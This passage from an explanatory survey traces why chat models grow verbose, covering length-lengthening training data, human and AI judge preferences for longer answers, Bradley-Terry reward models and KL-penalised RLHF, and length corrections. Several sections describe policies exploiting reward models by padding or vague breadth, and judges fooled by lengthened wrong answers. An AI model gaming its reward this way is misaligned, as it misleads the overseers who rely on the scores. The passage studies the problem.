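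The researchers discard results that are less than 20% longer than the original, repeat themselves or lack a proper ending. They also remove the shortest fifth of the texts and drop other shorter ones at random. Then they train both copies on what remains and repeat the process. After three rounds, the average length rose from about 1,000 to about 8,000 words. The Qwen team built the method into its Qwen2.5 models.

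Changing one sentence in the prompt used to expand the training examples also changed how the final model laid out its text. The researchers ran all three rounds with a prompt asking for richer detail in each paragraph, and again with one asking for more examples and subparagraphs. Among texts of 4,000 to 6,000 words, those from the second version had 10% more paragraphs on average.

### Imitating wordier models

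Developers often use a stronger model to write or improve their training examples, and the trained model can pick up the stronger model's habits along with its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the long Alpaca answers, with a prompt suggesting that it might "adjust the level of details, add bullet points, or use comprehensive words". Training on the rewritten answers raised average output length from 937 to 1,170 characters for Mistral-7B and from 1,104 to 1,646 for Llama-2-13B, but slightly lowered it for Llama-2-7B. The researchers did not report how many bullet points the models wrote.

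Bai and colleagues argue that models trained on another model's answers also inherit its maximum answer length, which would explain why so many models in 2024 stopped at around 2,000 words.

More recent models can also learn from the long chains of working that reasoning models produce. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral AI describes adding different proportions of this reasoning to the training examples for its ordinary chat models. A larger share improved scores in science and mathematics but also brought "excessive reflection, internal monologues and backtracking". In the published sample, the model works on a problem about number bases and then writes "Wait, but let's check another way." Mistral judges this behaviour unsuitable for a general chat model, but does not report how much longer the answers became.

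Ordinary instruction tuning made the smallest of Mistral's separate reasoning models, with 3 billion parameters, verbose and repetitive. Some of its answers never ended, even though Mistral had filtered out examples with excessive repetition. The company reduced the problem by training the model to match the probabilities that a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, gave to every possible next token.

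This may have helped because an ordinary example shows only what came next. If the text continues after a paragraph, the model learns only to continue, whereas a larger model's probabilities can also show that stopping there was reasonable. Mistral did not test this explanation. For it to hold, the two models would also need to use the same end token, as the failed Qwen3 training with mismatched tokens showed.

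In a more recent test, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026, *LARFT*) trained four small Qwen and Llama models on 8,732 examples drawn from answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each request stated a length between 10 and 4,000 words. After instruction tuning, all four models came closer to the requested length on a benchmark of long writing tasks. On a benchmark of short tasks, all four got worse, with average errors 1.6 to 4.3 times as large as before. The error measure doesn't distinguish between answers that are too long and too short, so these results don't prove that the models became verbose.

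Zhang and colleagues suspect that long examples dominated the loss. A 4,000-word answer contributes about 400 times as many tokens as a ten-word answer, but each has only one end token. They also point out that imitation training uses only good answers, never one that is wrong because it exceeds the length limit.

### Length before the first word

If instruction tuning gives a model a default length for each kind of request, the network might contain some trace of it before the answer starts. Merzouk and colleagues used probes to find such a trace on school mathematics problems. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for one in ordinary chat requests. They recorded the activations of four instruction-tuned models after each request, let the models answer, and trained small neural networks to predict the answer's length from the activations.

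The predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths. They were less accurate but still worked when the researchers trained the probes on one collection of requests and tested them on another. The correlation was positive but weaker for the pretrained versions of the same four models. Dong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the model's internal information about length. The prompts could explain part of the difference, because the pretrained models needed sample questions and answers to show them the format.

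The models could make little use of this information when asked to estimate the length of their answers in advance. Most of the tuned models did only slightly better than chance, and far worse than the probes.

For verbosity, this would mean that the penicillin answer was probably already going to be long when the model wrote Fleming's name. The extra length would not come from a failure to detect that the question had been answered. But Dong and colleagues, unlike Merzouk and colleagues, did not test whether the activations they measured influence length.

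*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested predictions of up to eight tokens ahead and found that a model's activations during step-by-step reasoning generally held little information about the steps to come. The paper also warns that a probe can predict length without detecting any plan. In one of its tasks, the length of the reasoning is normally proportional to the length of the input, which the model has already read. A request for 20 books with three interpretations of each contains the same kind of clue, so a probe that predicted the length of the list might only be detecting the number 20.

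## Why people and AI judges favour longer answers

Unlike instruction tuning, which gives a model single answers to copy, preference training uses comparisons between answers. It can therefore teach the model that one answer is worse than another because it is too long, but whether it does depends on which answers the judges choose.

### One prompt, two answers, one choice

OpenAI (2022) described the procedure when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers talked with the chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons. Each yields one preference label, consisting of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

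The label doesn't record why the trainer chose an answer or whether the choice was close. If a trainer picks an answer because it avoids a factual mistake, and that answer is also 150 words longer, the label is the same as if the trainer had picked it for its length. A reward model trained on such labels has to infer what the trainers valued from many examples.

Length also affects raters and users differently. At 240 words a minute, a user spends 50 seconds reading 200 unnecessary words. A rater has to read both answers to compare them, so choosing the shorter one saves no time. If the extra text contains one mildly useful fact, the rater has a reason to choose the longer answer and almost no reason to reject it.

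Raters have little time for checking. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of about three minutes per human comparison, or $0.75 at $15 an hour. That is not long to verify the claims in two detailed answers, but raters can see at a glance which one is longer. The paper's own GPT-4 comparisons cost about $0.05 each, and this lower cost is the main attraction of AI judges.

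OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose" partly because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive" and partly because of over-optimisation, which means training a model too hard against an imperfect reward. This explanation deserves some weight because OpenAI was describing its own data, but it gave no figures. The word "look" also leaves open whether the longer answers were more comprehensive.

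### What written guidelines say about length

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how its models should behave. The first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), states that OpenAI intended researchers and data labellers to use it when creating RLHF data, and that parts of it came from documentation OpenAI had already used for that purpose. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours.

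OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives reasons for both longer and shorter responses. The case for longer ones is that the assistant should be thorough, detailed and educational, take on laborious tasks without complaint, and produce something the user can use immediately, such as a complete email. The case for shorter ones is that it should leave out redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money, and avoid answers that a token limit would cut off.

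In OpenAI's examples, an assistant asked for the capital of France should reply with one sentence naming Paris. By that standard, the 300-word penicillin answer is a failure. But OpenAI marks a bare estimate of the number of piano tuners in Chicago as a violation because it lacks an explanation. More generally, the assistant should write at length about complicated or sensitive topics and when giving step-by-step advice, and reply briefly when the user is chatting, bouncing ideas around or asking a simple factual question.

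OpenAI's guidance on lists depends on whether the user is reading or listening. If a user types a request for every week between two dates about five months apart, the assistant should write out all 23, and refusing to do so is a violation. In a spoken conversation about planning a birthday party, the assistant should mention a few considerations and ask whether the user wants more. OpenAI marks a bulleted list of seven items as a violation in the spoken case because it "overloads user with detail".

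The guidelines don't specify how many extra words a minor fact justifies. A rater choosing between two correct answers to a question about sleep, one of 60 words and one of 200, could defend either choice from the same guidelines.

Guidelines asking for efficiency also didn't eliminate overlong answers. In May 2026, two years after the first draft of the Model Spec, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant brought "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025, and its announcements of those revisions mention no change to the guidance on length.

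### How far human raters lean

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs in a widely used preference dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Saito and colleagues found the same tendency in that dataset. The preference is modest, and the figure doesn't show whether raters liked length itself or something that tends to come with it, such as a more complete explanation.

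Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors question two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. For each question, a model rewrote an answer to make it wordier, then rewrote the result to remove the wordiness. Because both versions were rewrites, any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

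The researchers did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature was weakly associated with losing the human vote (average correlation −0.12). So people generally do not seem to reward these features much when little else changes. This fits the idea that raters in ordinary datasets often choose the longer answer for its content.

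Lists were an exception. Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs of answers from a popular set of training data. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. In their controlled pairs, people and reward models both strongly favoured lists, to about the same degree.

A smaller study found a weaker preference. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) showed two people 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. With 30 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, so this doesn't contradict the other result by much.

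Longer text can also make people trust an answer more than they should. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had people read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants weren't choosing between two answers, but a rater who can't check the facts could easily make the same mistake.

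### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model instructed to pick the better of two answers to a request. Simple repetition could fool some early judges. Saito and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Zheng and colleagues took answers to questions such as "What are examples of fruits that are round?" and lengthened the lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repetitive version more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it less than 10% of the time.

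GPT-4 still favoured longer answers in more natural cases. Saito and colleagues had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative requests, including a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as draws. When the answers differed greatly in word count, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one.

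As Saito and colleagues point out, the longer blog posts may have been better. They therefore compared GPT-4's choices with the human labels in Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer but often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one. It had apparently learned the human preference for longer answers in a stronger form.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three newer AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models. They report that models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of cases and the list version in 89.5%. The 60.1% figure isn't far above the 50% expected from a judge with no preference, but the AI judges differed from people more on length and vagueness than on the other features.

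The vagueness result may matter as much for verbosity as the length result does. The researchers define a vague answer as one that covers many aspects of a question without saying anything specific about them. In one of their examples, the vague version says that exercise helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being, while the other version explains how exercise reduces visceral fat. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of these pairs. A language model trained with such a reward model could score well by mentioning more things, each briefly.

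A weakness of the length test is that a judge who prefers the wordy answer in the published example might be rewarding information rather than length. The short answer lists improved heart health, stronger muscles and reduced stress as benefits of exercise. The wordy one is badly written, but it adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone.

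### When the longer answer is worse

A preference for length is harder to defend if the longer answer is worse. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. The researchers had a large model lengthen the worse answer in each pair, told it to keep the original conclusion as far as possible, and measured how often two small judge models then picked that answer.

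| Judge | Version of the worse answer | Average length (tokens) | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 183 | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lengthened | 375 | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lengthened, then cut back | 175 | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 210 | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Lengthened | 426 | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Lengthened, then cut back | 199 | 29.9% |

Doubling the length of the worse answer made both judges less accurate than chance. Cutting the text back to roughly its original length removed the effect. The added text therefore caused the drop in accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether the judges responded to its length or to its content, which might have made a bad answer sound better supported.

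The rewriting could also have repaired some of the bad answers. Lai and colleagues checked for this using samples from a different dataset, JudgeBench, rewritten to exploit three biases. The share of pairs whose two answers were equivalent rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%, far too little to explain a jump of more than 30 points. However, both judges are small models, and a developer in 2026 would probably use a much stronger one.

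Soumik tested five judges, most of them larger. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and written to add no new facts. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The length score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The markdown score is calculated the same way for formatted and plain versions.

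| Judge | Length score | Markdown score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer. Claude's lean was a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance unless most of the other pairs were ties, so it's safer to conclude only that Claude did not favour length. Claude did strongly favour markdown, so using a judge that doesn't reward padding might not stop a model from overusing bullet points.

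Soumik also cut 25 comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. This proves little about the Gemini and Llama judges, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score. GPT-4o and Claude did not favour longer answers on the padded pairs, so their results are better evidence that they detected missing content. The test doesn't cover cases like the penicillin question, where the short answer is already complete.

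Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding reduced Claude's preference for markdown (from 0.68 to 0.49) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's (from 0.76 to 0.60). Soumik found no method that consistently reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

### Is it a bias?

Researchers disagree about length partly because they define bias differently. For Saito and colleagues, an AI judge is biased if it departs from human raters, because it is meant to replace them. A judge that matched the raters' preference for length exactly would be unbiased by this definition, even if the raters had that preference only because the extra reading was no burden to them. Soumik counts any preference between two answers with the same facts as bias. Lai and colleagues define bias as choosing the worse answer, which is harder to excuse as a matter of taste than the other two.

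Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat length as a shortcut that has little to do with quality. By contrast, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits what makes an answer win into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and non-toxic. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. On this account, judges favour long answers mostly because they contain more information.

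This explanation fits the judges' success at spotting truncated answers. It also fits MA-Bench, where GPT-6 Astra's planning briefs met more of the criteria once the researchers lifted the word limit. It doesn't explain why three of Soumik's five judges chose expansions written to contain no new facts, or why small judges preferred lengthened versions of worse answers. Judges seem to favour longer answers both for their extra content and for length itself, in proportions that vary from judge to judge.

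Even if judges prefer longer answers only for the information in them, that preference can still make models verbose. A user who asks only who discovered penicillin doesn't need the history of its production, but a judge who scores answers by how much information they contain will prefer the answer that includes it. Preference labels usually come from someone other than the user who asked, so they may not reflect whether that user wanted the extra information.

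There is much less evidence about when users want short answers than about what raters choose. One hint is that OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's default thinking time in January 2026 because, according to its release notes, it had observed that users preferred faster responses. This concerns the wait before an answer rather than the answer's length, but it is still relevant because raters comparing two finished texts don't experience that wait.

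Users also differ, and a judge may not adapt to them. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six AI judges and reward models invented user profiles, some preferring concise answers and others verbose ones. Without a profile, the models tended to prefer verbose and confident language. With a full profile of the user's values and all their style preferences, the best model chose the answer that suited the user about 75% of the time. Accuracy was above 99% when the profile included only the relevant preferences.

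The second number partly reflects the test's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had scored perfectly under that condition. The figures also combine verbosity with other preferences. Still, the results suggest that a judge can follow a clear preference for brevity but fail to apply it when it is mixed with other details about the user.

Ordinary preference labels don't include a profile of the rater. If 60% of raters want a detailed answer to a question and 40% want a brief one, a model trained to produce the most popular answer will write the detailed one for everyone.

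### Taking length out of the comparison

Developers also use AI judges to rank finished models, where a preference for length lets a model climb by writing more. One remedy is to estimate how much length contributes to winning and then subtract it. In its simplest form, the calculation assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + β × d)

where q_A and q_B are the strengths of the two models, d is how much longer A's answer is, and β is how strongly the judge responds to length. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting this formula to many comparisons gives estimates of q and β. Setting d to zero then gives an estimate of how often A would win if the answers were equally long.

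Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons, so the value inside the brackets is about 0.41. If the length term contributes 0.25, removing it leaves 0.16, which gives A a length-controlled win rate of 54%.

AlpacaEval, the benchmark from the experiments with long training examples, has used such a correction since 2024. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added a term for the difficulty of each request and made the effect of length level off when the two answers differ greatly in length. To see how easily a model could game the original ranking, they told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose and compared these answers with its usual ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose, and the correction changed these to about 42% and 52%.

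The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Those votes were not corrected for length, so the improvement suggests that the AI judge had been rewarding length more than people do, as Saito and colleagues had found with different data.

*Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024), a study by Chatbot Arena's operators, then measured how style affected their own voters. It added four terms to the ranking formula, for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of about 0.25, compared with about 0.03 for lists. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by one standard deviation would get about 56% of the votes, while the same advantage in lists would give about 51%. When the ranking controlled for length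 and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

These voters were mostly judging answers to their own questions, so their votes are better evidence of what users want than hired raters' judgements are. The result somewhat supports the view that users like longer answers. But Arena visitors see both answers before they vote, and many come to test models rather than because they need an answer.

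Neither correction separates padding from useful content. If a model's longer answers win because they explain more, the length term also includes the benefit of the explanation. Hu and colleagues proposed comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead, which avoids estimating β. That method shows which model writes the better 300-word answer, but not whether the question needed 300 words.

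## How a reward that favours length makes a model write more

In RLHF, preference labels that lean towards longer answers affect the language model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answer a judge would choose. They then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each step can strengthen a mild preference for length.

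### From labels to scores

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. For each label, training reduces the loss

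loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

by raising the score of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

The formula doesn't specify which features of an answer should raise its score. Suppose a reward model could detect only which of two answers was longer. In Anthropic's dataset, raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so this model would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, points higher. A real reward model processes the full text, but length can still help it predict the label when the other features it detects don't show which answer is better.

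### Training against the scores

A policy trained on the reward alone could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise the average, over the answers the policy writes, of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the whole answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name, and β sets the penalty's strength. (This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for length-controlled rankings.) Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from settling on a single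 high-scoring answer.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that achieves the best possible balance between reward and penalty:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses β = 0.04. At that value, if one answer's reward is 0.04 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7.

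As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of stopping at each token, so its answers average 200 tokens, and the reward depends only on length, adding 0.0001 points per token. With β = 0.04, the reward multiplies the probability of an n-token answer by exp(0.0025 × n). In the original model, the probability of an answer length falls by a factor of 0.995 with each additional token. The reward multiplies that factor by about 1.0025, giving roughly 0.9975. This corresponds to a stopping probability of 0.25% and an average answer of about 400 tokens.

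| Reward per token | Reward per token divided by β | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00125 | 266 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 399 |
| 0.00015 | 0.00375 | 793 |
| 0.00019 | 0.00475 | 3,809 |
| 0.0002 | 0.005 | about 80,000 |
| 0.00021 | 0.00525 | no finite mean |

The limit is reached when the reward per token divided by β equals −ln(0.995), or about 0.00501. The reward then fully offsets the 0.5% shrinkage, so probability no longer falls with length and the probabilities can't be rescaled to add up to 1. No best policy exists, because any policy could be improved by writing more. Lamparth and colleagues derive a similar limit for a reward that grows with the square of some feature of the answer.

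With a reward of 0.0001 per token, an answer 200 tokens longer than its rival would score only 0.02 points more. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would win 50.5% of comparisons, which few tests of a judge could distinguish from no preference. This reward still doubles the average length in the illustration, because the KL penalty for halving such a small stopping probability is low. Doubling the length raises the average reward by about 0.020 points and incurs a penalty of about 0.012.

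The 0.32 points from Anthropic's labels would be more than enough. Spread evenly over 100 extra tokens, they come to 0.0032 per token, about 16 times the limit for β = 0.04.

### Where real training differs

Real training is more complicated than the illustration, in ways that mostly limit length. A real reward also depends on content, so padding can lose more points for being dull or wrong than it gains for being long. A real model's stopping probability varies. Training also ends well before the theoretical optimum. Singhal and colleagues usually trained for 150 to 200 steps and capped answers at 156 or 256 tokens, which kept the mean length finite.

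The reward may also stop rising with length. In a 2025 study of Anthropic's dataset, Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores from their own reward model. The scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. If the reward in the illustration stopped rising at 100 tokens, the mean length could not exceed about 300 tokens, however large the reward per token was. But the answers their uncorrected reward models scored highest averaged under 180 tokens, so the 100-token figure may not apply to models that write much longer answers.

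The value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), the average score gap between better and worse answers on the RewardBench2 test was 10.7 points for one reward model and 2.8 for another. Some developers rescale the scores before training, as Shen and colleagues did.

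### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect in actual RLHF. They took models based on Llama-7B that had already gone through instruction tuning, and trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They did this in three settings:

- **WebGPT** has general questions with long answers, and people supplied the preference labels.
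- **Stack** has technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- **RLCD** has conversations in which a model wrote both answers under different instructions. For example, an instruction to be unhelpful produced the answer that counts as rejected.

Answers got longer in all three. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from this, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If the policy had only shifted towards longer answers, the rewards within each group would not have changed.

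They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, and it falls as the answer gets shorter or longer than that. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AI judges built to imitate human raters then compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model.

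| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after normal training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight starting-model answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

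On WebGPT, almost the whole gain in reward came from writing more, and only 2.0% came from other changes. The 2.0% figure is uncertain because so few answers before and after training had similar lengths. A second run with three times the KL penalty left more overlap in length and put the share at 15.1%, which is still small. Stack's share may be higher partly because its starting answers were already close to the length cap, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

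The length formula matched the learned reward models to within two percentage points in every setting. By this measure, training the policy with reward models learned from tens of thousands of comparisons added little beyond what it could gain from being rewarded for a target length.

The AI judges may have favoured length themselves, but that can't explain the whole result, and some of the added length was evidently useful. Keeping the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model produced longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD than training on length alone did, but those answers did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the trained model did better because the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-trained model wrote longer answers, but its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT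 and 51% on RLCD.

One of their examples shows both effects. A multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before RLHF, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After RLHF, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and then wrote seven more sentences about magnetic separation and why the other options were wrong.

A further experiment suggests that the reward, rather than PPO itself, made the answers longer. The researchers trained a reward model on labels for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. This model tended to give longer answers lower scores, and using it for PPO training did not make answers longer.

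### Why the reward model exaggerates the labels

The labels in these datasets favoured length only moderately. The longer answer was labelled better in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But when the researchers sampled eight answers to the same prompt and scored them, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little about which answer was better. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, and raters choose the longer answer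 slightly more often than not, so a reward model that learns little else will end up relying on length.

This would explain how a preference as mild as 58% can change behaviour so much. The effect would also be stronger when the labels are harder to predict from anything other than length. Better labels might therefore reduce length bias even if raters liked long answers just as much.

### Early corrections

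To balance the data, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the AI judges preferred them to the normally trained policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so without length it did little better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

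Changes to the PPO stage helped less. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred answers from the normally trained policy. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. In every run that trained successfully, answers still became longer than the starting model's.

Shen and colleagues found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's data gave higher scores to longer answers. To try to separate length from quality, they trained two models together on the same labels. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million and was trained with a higher learning rate and with random noise in its input that obscured the meaning of the text. The small model should therefore pick up simple patterns such as length, leaving the main model to learn whatever else the labels reflect. The researchers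 then discarded the small model and used only the main one, whose scores varied less with length, for PPO.

To target length directly, Zhao and colleagues trained a small fitting model to predict the reward model's scores from only the number of tokens in an answer. Training alternates between updating the fitting model and adjusting the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with the fitting model's predictions. Because the fitting model can learn a curve, the correction doesn't assume that each extra token changes the score by the same amount.

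They tested reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on pairs that raters had already judged.

| Reward model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The uncorrected Gemma model did worse than chance when raters had chosen the shorter answer. Correction changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point in both models, so reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden nearly all of the improvement.

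When Zhao and colleagues used the corrected reward models to relabel the training pairs for DPO, the average answer fell from 254 to 174 tokens for Qwen and from 267 to 189 for Gemma, and length-controlled win rates rose. They did not run PPO because they thought it would take too many resources. In PPO the policy keeps generating new answers, so there are far more chances for training to reinforce answers that exploit the reward model's remaining weaknesses. They also acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers to some questions, in which case removing all correlation with length would remove part of what raters wanted.

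### Reward models that penalise length

Some developers now curate their preference data to avoid length bias. Fein and colleagues tested four recent public reward models trained on such data, three from the Skywork series and one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one based on the DeBERTa language model. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers can be made longer without changing the result.

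For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct answer is concise | Accuracy when the correct answer is verbose |
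|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when the two were about equally long. Its 83.7% score on verbose solutions therefore reflects their length rather than their mathematics. The four newer models were much better at recognising correct solutions, but their scores fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when the correct solution was long.

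Fein and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues, whose papers share several authors, attribute the reversal to data curation. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing finished reward models that also differ in other ways. In addition, a small model wrote the expansions, and any errors it introduced would have justified lower scores.

The reversal doesn't show that current reward models favour brevity in general. Even the "concise" solutions ran to 171 words, so the test doesn't show whether a reward model would rate "Alexander Fleming" as a complete answer. Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of AlpacaEval's more varied prompts and calculated the correlation between score and length within each prompt. It was slightly positive for the three Skywork models (0.065 to 0.134), slightly negative for AllenAI's (−0.061), and 0.168 for DeBERTa. These correlations are far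 lower than those from 2023, although the prompts and the models that wrote the answers were different.

The results are less favourable when answers to many prompts are pooled. On RewardBench2, the pooled correlations for the newer models ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Pooled figures are a weaker guide to what training will do, because the Bradley-Terry fit compares only answers to the same prompt and does not determine whether answers to one prompt should score higher than answers to another. If prompts that need long answers also happen to receive high scores, the pooled correlation will be positive even if length never helps an answer score higher than others to the same prompt.

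The difference between pooled and within-prompt correlations also matters when correcting a reward model's length bias. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that had cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was further from zero than before.

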